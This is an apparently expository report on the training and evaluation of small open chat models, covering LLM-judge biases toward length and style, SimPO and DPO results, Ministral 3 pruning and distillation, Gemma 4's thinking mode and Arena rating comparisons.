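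Longer answers explain only a small part of the SimPO result. The model's answers grew by 17%. Its raw win rate rose by 28 points, from 38.1% to 65.9%, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points. Most of the gap between the judge and voters must therefore have another cause.

Smaller models can show the length problem more clearly. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained a 0.5B Qwen model with eight kinds of preference training. Six raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate, but seven lowered the length-controlled win rate. Most of the changes were about as large as the standard deviation of 1.7 points, so no single result is strong evidence, but the pattern suggests that the models learned to write longer answers more than better ones.

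Like Arena's style correction, the length correction may remove too much, and it doesn't address other biases. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that developers can still inflate scores on such benchmarks, even length-controlled ones.

### Formatting, tone and the judge's own relatives

Meng and colleagues compare two SimPO-trained models' answers to a question about what language people in Argentina speak. One model replies in a single sentence that it is Spanish. The other, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adds a numbered list on the grammar, slang and accent of the local dialect. The second answer is better formatted and more detailed, as the researchers say, but it includes the false claim that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" with a "sh" sound, which belongs to "ll" and "y". A judge comparing the two answers could easily reward the list and miss the error.

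In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated five qualities separately as well as giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations alone do not prove that style drives the verdict. A judge may rate every quality highly because it rates the answer highly overall, and the researchers point out that the five qualities are not independent.

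In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers spoiled one high-scoring 8B model's answers in four ways and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Making an important fact wrong in every answer lowered the model's score by only an eighth. The comparison with sarcasm is not quite fair, because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence and a factual error may change only one. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may also miss errors a stronger one would catch. Still, this judge penalized short answers more than wrong ones, while many users would prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

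Judges also tend to favour their own answers and answers from models trained on their outputs. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of answers. Mistral Large finished 7.7 points behind Claude 3 Opus when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15.1 points behind when Claude was, and 2.0 points behind when Mistral Large was. The order of the five models compared never changed, so they regard this bias as real but usually smaller than the differences between models. Still, the gap varied by 13 points, which is enough to decide whether a small model or a large one with a similar score ranks higher.

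This bias is a less obvious explanation for SimPO than for Zephyr, because GPT-4 chose Zephyr's preferred answers, while Gemma wrote its own training answers and ArmoRM picked among them. ArmoRM could still have passed on some of GPT-4's preferences if its training data included GPT-4's judgements.

### Knowledge, safety and following instructions

Gemma-2-9B's test scores held steady after SimPO training, while its ratings from the judge model rose sharply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's test scores did not always hold steady. After Meng and colleagues released a SimPO version of that model, users told them it had become worse at other tasks, and they repeated the training at different learning rates, which control how much each step changes the parameters.

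| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, lowest learning rate | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, middle learning rate | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, highest learning rate (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The judge scored the last version highest, although it had lost 21 points in school mathematics and 7 in general knowledge. This 8B model also scored 19 points higher than Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The damage was avoidable, since the version trained at the middle learning rate scored 9 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 but kept nearly all of the model's abilities. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would still have chosen the damaged model. It is unclear why Gemma did not suffer the same damage. Its results hardly changed with the learning rate, and the researchers suspect some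 underlying difference between the two models.

Feuer and colleagues looked for the same divergence across more training recipes. They combined 19 existing tests, containing about 152,000 questions with known answers, into scores for world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. They then trained Llama-3-8B on three SFT datasets, with and without DPO on UltraFeedback.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
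|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised all three Arena-Hard scores and lowered world knowledge scores by one to two points each time. The changes in instruction-following were within the margins of error, which were about 3.5 points. Safety improved, though only the Magpie model gained more than a point.

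Comparisons between models trained on different data give even more reason to doubt the judge. After DPO, the Tülu model scored higher than the Magpie model on knowledge, instruction-following and safety, but the judge gave the Magpie model an Arena-Hard score more than three times as high. In another comparison, an 8B model of this kind ranked above GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers. They conclude that judges' preferences do not track these three abilities. All the trained models were 8B, so the study does not show whether preference training would have the same drawbacks in larger models.

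### What a high correlation with votes can hide

The main arguments for these benchmarks are their low cost and their agreement with human judgments. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes AlpacaEval as fast, cheap, replicable and validated against 20,000 human annotations. Arena is too slow and expensive for a developer comparing twenty versions of a model in a week. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Arena's and found a correlation of 0.94, which length control raised to 0.98. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Arena, though across only eight models.

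The 0.98 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark places one of the 38 models 13 places too high and otherwise has the order right. Thirteen other models each drop one place, so Σd² = 13² + 13 = 182, and ρ = 1 − 1,092 / 54,834 ≈ 0.98. A benchmark can therefore have a correlation this high and still seriously misplace one model. Most of the agreement comes from pairs that are easy to rank, such as Alpaca-7B, with a length-controlled win rate of 5.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 50%.

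The models in the table of Arena ratings above fit this pattern. The judge and the voters ranked the four large models in the same order: the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, then Claude 3 Opus, then Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They disagreed only about the two 9B models. Voters ranked Gemma-2-9B last, while the judge ranked it above Claude 3 Opus even before SimPO. A rank correlation also ignores the size of each gap, so it cannot show that SimPO's gain with the judge was more than six times its gain with voters.

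Agreement with votes is also a limited standard, since voters do not have to check facts either. Across the eight models that Feuer and colleagues compared, Arena's votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, two large collections of checkable tests. Arena-Hard's scores correlated with them at only 0.51 and 0.40. These estimates are rough because there are so few models, but Arena-Hard's judge appears to follow tested capability less closely than Arena's voters do.

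A past correlation may also fail once developers start to optimize for the benchmark. Dubois and colleagues give the example of length, which can be a reasonable indicator of quality as long as nobody writes longer answers just to win. The same could happen with any feature that raises scores from both a judge and a reward model. Small open models are especially vulnerable to this, because their developers can train and compare many versions for little money and often have only automatic scores to choose by. Meng and colleagues used only automatic scores while developing their model, then submitted it to Arena to see whether people agreed.

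## Ministral 3 and Gemma 4: how small chat models are made in 2026

The SimPO experiment changed only Gemma-2-9B's preference training, so the effect of that change was easy to see. Developers of recent small models usually change the base model, the teacher, the training data and the amount of reasoning before each answer at once, which makes alignment only one possible source of the gains. Mistral AI, which made Zephyr's base model, and Google have each described a recent open-weight family in enough detail to separate some of these sources.

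### Cutting three small models out of a larger one

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters by shrinking an existing 24B model, Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral removed parts of the 24B model until 14B parameters remained, then trained the result to recover. It then cut the 14B model down to 8B and the 8B model down to 3B, training again after each cut. The new models needed between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of training text, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, but this excludes the text used to train the 24B parent.

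Pruning removes parameters from a trained model. To choose what to remove, Mistral ran a large batch of text through the model and measured how much each part contributed. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers modify in turn. Mistral kept the layers that enlarged these numbers most. Within each remaining layer, it dropped the units whose average output was closest to zero. It also shortened the list with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most, and kept those. The 14B model has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token, and the 3B model has 26 layers and 3,072 numbers per token.

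Pruning damages a model, and Mistral repaired the damage with distillation. Ordinary base training teaches a model only which token came next in the text. Here, the student learned to match the probabilities that Mistral Small 3.1 gave to every possible next token v, using the forward KL loss:

loss = Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a", and the teacher gives "cup" 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "glass" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0.3 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25 ≈ 0.23. If the next word happens to be "mug", ordinary training makes only "mug" more probable. Distillation also teaches the student that "cup" is the likelier word and that "glass" is possible but rare.

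Mistral compared teacher models while keeping the rest of the training the same. The 14B model learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In a test on the 3B model, training with a post-trained teacher instead of a base-model teacher led to much better results in mathematics and code, but made almost no difference to knowledge.

The table compares the resulting base models with their parent. TriviaQA tests factual recall, MATH tests solving competition math problems, and MBPP tests writing short Python programs.

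| Test (%) | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |

The 3B model solves more mathematics problems than its parent, which is eight times its size, but scores 20 points lower on TriviaQA. At this point the small model had not yet had any alignment training of its own.

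A controlled study by He, Yen and colleagues (2026), *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, may explain part of this split. They took a 1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, with and without distillation from a teacher model. Distillation improved reasoning, but at every setting the model recalled fewer facts than after ordinary training. When the model started from random parameters, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

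The researchers trace this to the teacher's confidence. Teachers predict the next token more confidently in mathematics than in general text, and students first learn the facts their teacher predicts confidently. By the end of its initial training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth with the highest teacher confidence and 5% in the fifth with the lowest. Most of the facts it had yet to learn were therefore ones the teacher predicted with low confidence, and where that confidence was lowest, distillation reinforced the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. Mistral's students also began as trained models, so they may have had the same problem. But a 3B model has less room for facts in any case, and the text Mistral used for the new training could account for some of the gain in mathematics.

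### Supervised fine-tuning and online DPO

Mistral began training the chat versions, called Ministral 3 Instruct, with SFT, again using a teacher's token probabilities. This time the stronger Mistral Medium 3 was the better teacher. Mistral also compared a version of that teacher tuned only with SFT to one that had preference training as well. The preference-trained teacher always produced a substantially better student, and the advantage remained after the student's own preference training. A small model can therefore get some of its alignment from a larger one.

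The next stage was online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new pairs of answers and a reward model compares them. The pairs therefore contain the model's current mistakes, including any that the training itself has introduced. The developers of Zephyr and SimPO had instead collected all their pairs before training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes reliance on such fixed collections as a significant limitation.

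Mistral's reward model reads the conversation and both answers, and estimates the probability p that the first answer is better. Standard DPO would then treat one answer as the winner, but Mistral weights both answers by their probability of being preferred. A loss of this kind can be written as:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here d is the scaled difference inside the ordinary DPO loss, which measures how far training has favoured the first answer over the second. If p is 0.8, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.8, at d ≈ 1.39, and rises if d increases further. Ordinary DPO corresponds to p = 1, where a larger d always lowers the loss. When the reward model scores both answers equally, p is 0.5 and the loss is lowest at d = 0, so training favours neither answer.

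Small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and Mistral automatically marked any answer that did so as the loser in its pair. A fixed set of preference pairs might contain no examples of this fault. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs, but gives no figures for that comparison.

### Reinforcement learning for the reasoning versions

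Mistral also made reasoning versions, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It started again from the base models and trained them with SFT on a mixture of short and long worked reasoning. At 3B, ordinary SFT produced a wordy, unstable model that often repeated itself without stopping. Distilling from Magistral Small 1.2, a larger reasoning model, reduced the problem.

The next stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and become more probable, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less probable. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and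 the model learns nothing from the comparison. This is a good reason to remove very easy and very hard problems, as Mistral did.

The first round used mathematics, code and visual problems. In the second, a language model judged answers to general requests against a checklist, and the reward was the share of items each answer satisfied. Mistral also raised the maximum answer length from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because many attempts were reaching the limit before they finished, and this improved performance further.

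The reasoning models were good at hard problems but weaker in conversation, so Mistral finished their training with online DPO, hiding the chain of thought from the reward model. The 14B and 8B models improved substantially on public chat benchmarks. The 3B model did not improve significantly on them, but people rated it higher in Mistral's internal evaluations, so Mistral released the DPO version. Comparing each model before and after this final stage isolates the effect of preference training well.

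Training that raises test scores can also make answers less pleasant. In another experiment, Mistral added long reasoning examples to the SFT data for the ordinary chat models. Their science and mathematics scores rose, but they began to think aloud in their replies. In one example, the model is working towards the correct answer to a problem about number bases when it interrupts itself with "Wait, but let's check another way". Mistral considered this behaviour undesirable in a general chat model.

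### Results across sizes and against rivals

The table shows Mistral's own tests of the non-reasoning versions. Language models judge Arena-Hard and WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users.

| Model | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.7 | 65.1 | 87.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.9 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
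| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.8 | 66.3 | 94.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30.5 | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 43.8 | 56.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.8 | 49.1 | 75.9 |

The Ministral models share a recipe, and the larger ones score higher on every test. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model scores close to the 14B model, but the 3B model scores 20 points below the 8B. MATH scores fall much less, but the share of wrong answers rises from 9.6% at 14B to 17% at 3B.

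The 8B model beats Gemma 3 12B on all three tests, so Mistral achieved a similar result to Google's with fewer parameters. The paper claims that its 14B base model is significantly better than Gemma 3 12B on all benchmarks, but its own table shows Gemma ahead on TriviaQA, 78.8% to 74.9%.

The 14B Ministral model leads Qwen3 14B partly because Qwen3 14B is older. The two smaller Ministral models were compared with Qwen3-VL, a later release, and trailed it on Arena-Hard and MATH. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows how much difference a later release can make. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, the original Qwen3 4B scored 9.5, the original 8B scored 15.5, and an updated 4B model scored 43.4, so better training raised the 4B model's score far more than doubling its size did. The update also raised the 4B model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 19.1% to 47.4%.

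Among the reasoning versions, Ministral 3 3B scored 72.1% on AIME 2025, close to Qwen3 14B's 73.7%. On GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, it scored 53.4%, compared with 66.3% for Qwen3 14B. These are pass@16 scores, which normally count a problem as solved if any of sixteen attempts is right, so a user who asks once should expect lower accuracy.

### Gemma 4 E2B against Gemma 3 27B

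According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B, the smallest model in Google's new family, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFBench tests instruction-following. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Test (%) | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
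| LiveCodeBench | 29.1 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| IFBench | 32.0 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| MMMLU | 70.7 | 67.4 | 88.4 |

"Roughly matches" is fair as an average, but E2B is well ahead in mathematics and programming and behind on both broad knowledge tests. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemma 4* lists 60.0% and 67.6% as the multilingual scores, but these are the MMLU-Pro scores, and the multilingual gap is only about three points.

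The last column shows that size still matters a lot within the new generation. Gemma 4 31B is slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B but scores far higher than both older and smaller models. These tests all measure capability. Google reports Arena ratings only for its 31B and 26B models, so its claim about E2B does not concern perceived helpfulness.

The "tenth of the parameters" refers to effective parameters, which the "E" in the name stands for. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Most of the other 2.8 billion are in per-layer embeddings, and the rest handle images and sound. Per-layer embeddings are large tables that give each layer its own short list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Looking these numbers up takes very little computation. The tables hold 2.34 billion parameters, or about 255 for each of the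 262,000 possible tokens in each of the 35 layers, so processing one token uses only about 9,000 of them.

The effective count is a reasonable guide to the computation per token, but the other parameters still have to be stored and trained. By total parameters, E2B is about a fifth the size of Gemma 3 27B.

### Thinking time as a substitute for size

Google ran Gemma 4 with its thinking mode on, so the model wrote a chain of thought before each answer. Gemma 3 has no such mode. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a small model can apply more computation to a problem by writing out intermediate steps. This helps when the model can work out the answer, as in mathematics, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. E2B's wins and losses are consistent with thinking having contributed.

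Switching thinking mode on and off in the same model measures its effect directly. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4B Qwen model scored 77.1% with thinking and 53.0% without it, but thinking increased the tokens per answer from 1,943 to 8,728. *Exstill* (2026) reports a rise from 41.7% to 55.9% for Qwen3 4B on graduate-level science. It also cites earlier research in which extra computation let a small model beat one fourteen times its size on problems the small model could partly solve.

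Even with thinking on, E2B probably needs less computation than Gemma 3 27B. The computation for an answer is roughly the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If E2B writes 4.5 times as many tokens as the larger model, as the Qwen model did relative to its own shorter answers, its relative computation is 2.3 × 4.5 ≈ 10, against 27 for the larger model. E2B would have to write nearly 12 times as many tokens to need as much computation. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) found that thinking increased Gemma 4 31B's output six- to eightfold on a set of diagram problems, and with that increase E2B would still need less. However, the user has to wait for the extra tokens.

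Thinking does not explain all of E2B's gains. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026), an independent comparison, gives E2B 15 on a combined index of tests with thinking on, against 10 for Gemma 3 27B and 5 for Gemma 3n E2B, an earlier model built for the same devices. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis figures, gives E2B 12.1 with thinking off. If these scores are comparable, about seven of the ten points gained since Gemma 3n came without thinking. But in Google's own long-context tests, which it ran with thinking off, E2B trailed Gemma 3 27B on four of the six comparisons. In one of these, which required tracing connections through a large network, E2B scored 4.1 against 32.8.

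Thinking can also make a small model worse. *SmartIntent* (2026) tested models that turn requests about a building's equipment into commands in a strict format. On the standard set of requests, thinking lowered Qwen3.5 4B's share of valid outputs by 19 percentage points. It raised E2B's share by 12 points but nearly quadrupled that model's response time.

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how much computation an answer takes. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B used about 2.5 times as many output tokens as Gemma 4 31B to score three points more. Mistral AI claims in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) that the Instruct versions of its own models often write a tenth as many tokens as comparable models.

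### How much of the gain comes from alignment

Developers can improve a model of a given size before post-training begins. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two generations of Alibaba's base models. Qwen3 32B beat Qwen2.5 72B on 10 of 15 tests. Qwen3 4B scored 54.1% on MATH, against 49.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, and trailed it by about one point on MMLU. On these tests, changes in architecture and base training had roughly halved the number of parameters needed for similar scores.

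Google's reports give little reason to attribute Gemma 4's gains to a new kind of alignment. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large chat model, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from models trained on human feedback, from the results of running code, and from correct answers to mathematics problems. Google describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar, apart from the thinking mode. Better data or a better teacher could still have made the same methods more effective. Only the first of the three rewards depends on people's preferences, so even a clear gain from reinforcement learning would not necessarily be a gain from alignment.

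The strongest evidence for alignment training concerns the perceived quality of answers. A final round of online DPO improved Mistral's 8B and 14B reasoning models on chat benchmarks, and using a preference-trained teacher improved its Instruct models. Neither result shows that preference training gave a small model the knowledge or problem-solving ability of a larger one.

Distillation makes the sources harder to separate, because a small model can acquire several of them from one teacher. If the teacher has already been post-trained, even the student's base model has learned from an aligned model. Alibaba found that distilling its small models from large ones gave better results than giving each the full four-stage post-training, and took a tenth of the GPU time.

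A fairer test of Google's claim would compare E2B with a version of Gemma 3 27B given the same post-training, including the thinking mode. Ivison and colleagues did something similar with Llama 2 70B in 2023, and the older, larger model moved back ahead of Zephyr.

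## Small and mid-sized models in the Arena's public votes

Google entered its two largest Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, on Arena, but tested the smallest ones only on capability. Arena also lists many families of older open-weight models in several sizes, so its ratings can show how much voters favour larger models over smaller ones in the same family.

### Gemma 4 against models many times its size

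In April 2026, Gemma 4 31B had an Arena rating of 1,452, according to Google DeepMind. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B had 1,450, and Z.ai's GLM-5 had 1,456. With ratings this close, Gemma's expected win rate against either model is within one percentage point of 50%. Yet Qwen has 13 times as many parameters as Gemma, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, has 24 times as many.

The gap in size narrows against GLM-5 and reverses against Qwen3.5-397B when measured by active parameters, the ones used for each token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 17 billion for Qwen and 40 billion for GLM-5, which are both mixture-of-experts models. Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so all its parameters are active, and it does nearly twice as much computation per token as Qwen and about three quarters as much as GLM-5. Its clearest advantage is in memory. Uncompressed, at two bytes per parameter, it takes up 64 gigabytes,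 while GLM-5 would need about 1,500.

Gemma 4 26B is small both in total parameters and in parameters used per token, which number only 3.8 billion. In June 2026 its Arena rating was 1,438 ± 8, level with the thinking version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1,436 ± 5. The DeepSeek model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token.

Google's April figures also include Qwen3.5 27B, which is nearly the same size as Gemma 4 31B. It had 1,404 points, 48 fewer than Gemma, so Gemma would be expected to win 57% of votes between them. The 48-point gap is about as large as the 46 points Alibaba gained by going from this 27B model to its 397B one.

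By 22 November, Gemma 4 31B ranked 84th of 427 models on Arena, down from 43rd in June. Its rating had moved by only a point, so it fell mainly because newer models entered above it. It was 75 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and would be expected to win 39 of every 100 votes between the two.

Gemma 4 26B ranked 107th, six places above GPT-5 (High), OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. In a slightly earlier copy of Arena's table, the two had 1,437 ± 7 and 1,435 ± 5 points, so voters liked them about equally. That is a strong result for Gemma, which has 4 billion active parameters. GPT-5 (High) had ranked 26th as recently as February, according to Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026), which copies Arena's table.

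An even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, has overtaken the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Gemma ranked 295th with a rating of 1,303 ± 9, and GPT-4 ranked 307th with a rating of 1,288 ± 5. The 15-point lead exceeds the combined margin of error of about 10 points, but it means Gemma would be expected to win only 52 of every 100 votes between them. The models were also released two years apart, so the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of size.

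### Larger and smaller siblings

Comparisons within a model family give better evidence about the effect of size, because one developer usually trains all the members at about the same time and in a similar way. The table shows four such families, followed by two versions of one 32B model. The ranks are from 22 November 2026, and the ratings are from the slightly earlier copy.

| Model | Rating | Rank |
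|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,336 ± 4 | 252 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,293 ± 4 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 ± 4 | 354 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,365 ± 4 | 211 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,342 ± 10 | 244 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,303 ± 9 | 295 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 1,234 ± 6 | 339 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,234 ± 5 | 341 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 1,204 ± 6 | 357 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1,191 ± 7 | 362 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1,144 ± 10 | 391 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 1,091 ± 9 | 413 |
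| Tülu 3 70B | 1,286 ± 10 | 311 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1,221 ± 11 | 351 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 1,329 ± 6 | 257 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 1,286 ± 7 | 312 |

In all four families, larger models rank higher. The families cover different size ranges, so dividing each rating gap by the number of tenfold increases in size makes the gaps comparable. Llama 3.1 405B has about 51 times as many parameters as the 8B version, or log₁₀ 51 ≈ 1.7 tenfold increases. Its 125-point lead averages 73 points per tenfold increase. The same calculation gives 69 points for Tülu 3, 75 for Gemma 3 and 99 for Qwen1.5. With a lead of 69 to 99 points, the larger model would win 60% to 64% of votes.

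These figures probably understate the larger model's advantage when two models from the same family are compared directly. But even with the adjustment from *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a model with a tenth of the parameters would win about a third of the votes.

Adding parameters raises ratings less among larger models. Qwen1.5's rating rose by 100 points from 4B to 14B, but by only 43 from 14B to 110B, a proportionally larger increase in size. Its two largest versions are tied. Llama 3.1 gained 82 points from 8B to 70B and 43 from 70B to 405B, or 87 and 56 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

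A larger model does not always score higher than a smaller one from the same family, either. The 8B and 3B versions of IBM's Granite 4.2 both have 1,289 points, with margins of error of 11 and 12. The 30B version has 1,340.

### Different training at the same size

The two Olmo models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), both have 32 billion parameters, but only the Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. Voters put the Instruct version 43 points ahead, the same as Llama 3.1 405B's lead over Llama 3.1 70B. A change in training that added no parameters therefore made as much difference to voters as a nearly sixfold increase in size.

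Reasoning before the answer does not always lower ratings. In Cherry Studio's February table, the thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B was 32 points behind the ordinary version, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gained 20 points at its high reasoning setting. The Olmo result is more likely due to differences in post-training, which aimed Instruct more at ordinary conversation. The Think version may well be better at the hard problems that developers build reasoning models to solve, but few Arena visitors need help with such problems.

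Post-training can also make very little difference. Ai2 built Tülu 3 on the same Llama 3.1 base models that Meta used for its own assistants, so the two post-training recipes can be compared at two model sizes.

| Size | Meta's post-training | Ai2's post-training (Tülu 3) | Tülu 3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1,293 ± 4 | 1,286 ± 10 | −7 |
| 8B | 1,211 ± 4 | 1,221 ± 11 | +10 |
| Lead of the 70B model | 82 | 65 | |

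Neither difference between the recipes exceeds its combined margin of error, while the 70B model leads clearly under both. Two competent teams started from the same base models at around the same time and got similar ratings, and model size accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The largest gains at a fixed size came from replacing the whole model, including its base model. Gemma 2 27B has 1,290 points, Gemma 3 27B has 1,365 and Gemma 4 31B has 1,452. The two newer generations added 75 and 87 points, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds within a generation. This explains how Gemma 3 4B finished 13 points above Gemma 2 27B, a model nearly seven times its size. A small model can catch a much larger one from the previous generation, but the larger model's successor is usually ahead again.

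### How Arena separates style from strength

Arena's correction for style could change some of these gaps, because a developer can train a small model to write long, well-formatted answers more easily than to know more. The correction, which LMSYS introduced in 2024, adds the differences in style between two answers to the rating model as extra terms in a logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … )

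β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, which Arena rescales into ratings. Each z measures one difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is or how many more headings it has. Each γ is the weight that voters on average give to that difference. Without the z terms, this is the ordinary rating formula.

The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, and other pairs show the same pattern, length receives a positive weight. Wins by a model that always writes long answers then raise its estimated strength less.

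Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are longer by one unit of z. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41. If length has a weight of 0.25, it accounts for 0.25 of that 0.41, and the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. Adjusting for length reduces A's lead from 70 rating points to about 27.

The estimate depends on which features the regression includes. After LMArena noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally, its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale, from very negative to very positive. The regression also applies the same weights to every voter, and none of its terms measures whether an answer is correct.

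### What decided the votes on 105 models

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas added both accuracy and personal taste to the analysis. They used 128,317 English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, covering 105 models. For each answer, they recorded 13 features of style and had a language model, GLM 5.2, score factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, and the two models agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for an estimated 81% of answers.

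The study treats a vote as a choice among answer A, answer B and "both are bad". Each option has a value V to the voter, and the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = e^(V_A) / ( e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + e^(V_0) )

V_0 is the value of rejecting both answers. An answer's value is the sum of three terms: its style, weighted by the voter's tastes; a penalty for inaccuracy; and a fixed effect for the model that wrote it, which captures whatever voters like or dislike about that model's answers beyond measured style and accuracy. When a voter picks one of the two answers, the probability of picking A is σ(V_A − V_B). Differences in value are therefore in logits, and one logit equals about 174 rating points.

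The researchers then compared the 105 fixed effects with the models' scores on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, which averages benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. On average, models that scored ten points higher on the index had fixed effects 0.12 logits higher. The table lists this alongside the other estimates, for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt.

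| Advantage of one answer over another | Win rate | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Its model scores ten points higher on the index | 53% | 21 |
| It contains a table | 54% | 28 |
| Its accuracy score is 10 instead of 7 | 57% | 50 |
| It is one standard deviation longer | 60% | 68 |
| Its accuracy score is 7 instead of 3 | 73% | 175 |

Ten index points is a substantial difference, since the middle 80% of the models spanned 38 points. But the 53% reflects only the advantage that remains for a more capable model when both answers are equally accurate and have the same style. In a simpler version of the analysis, controlling for the characteristics of the answers reduced the association between benchmark scores and votes by about half. A good part of more capable models' lead seems to come from more accurate and better-presented answers.

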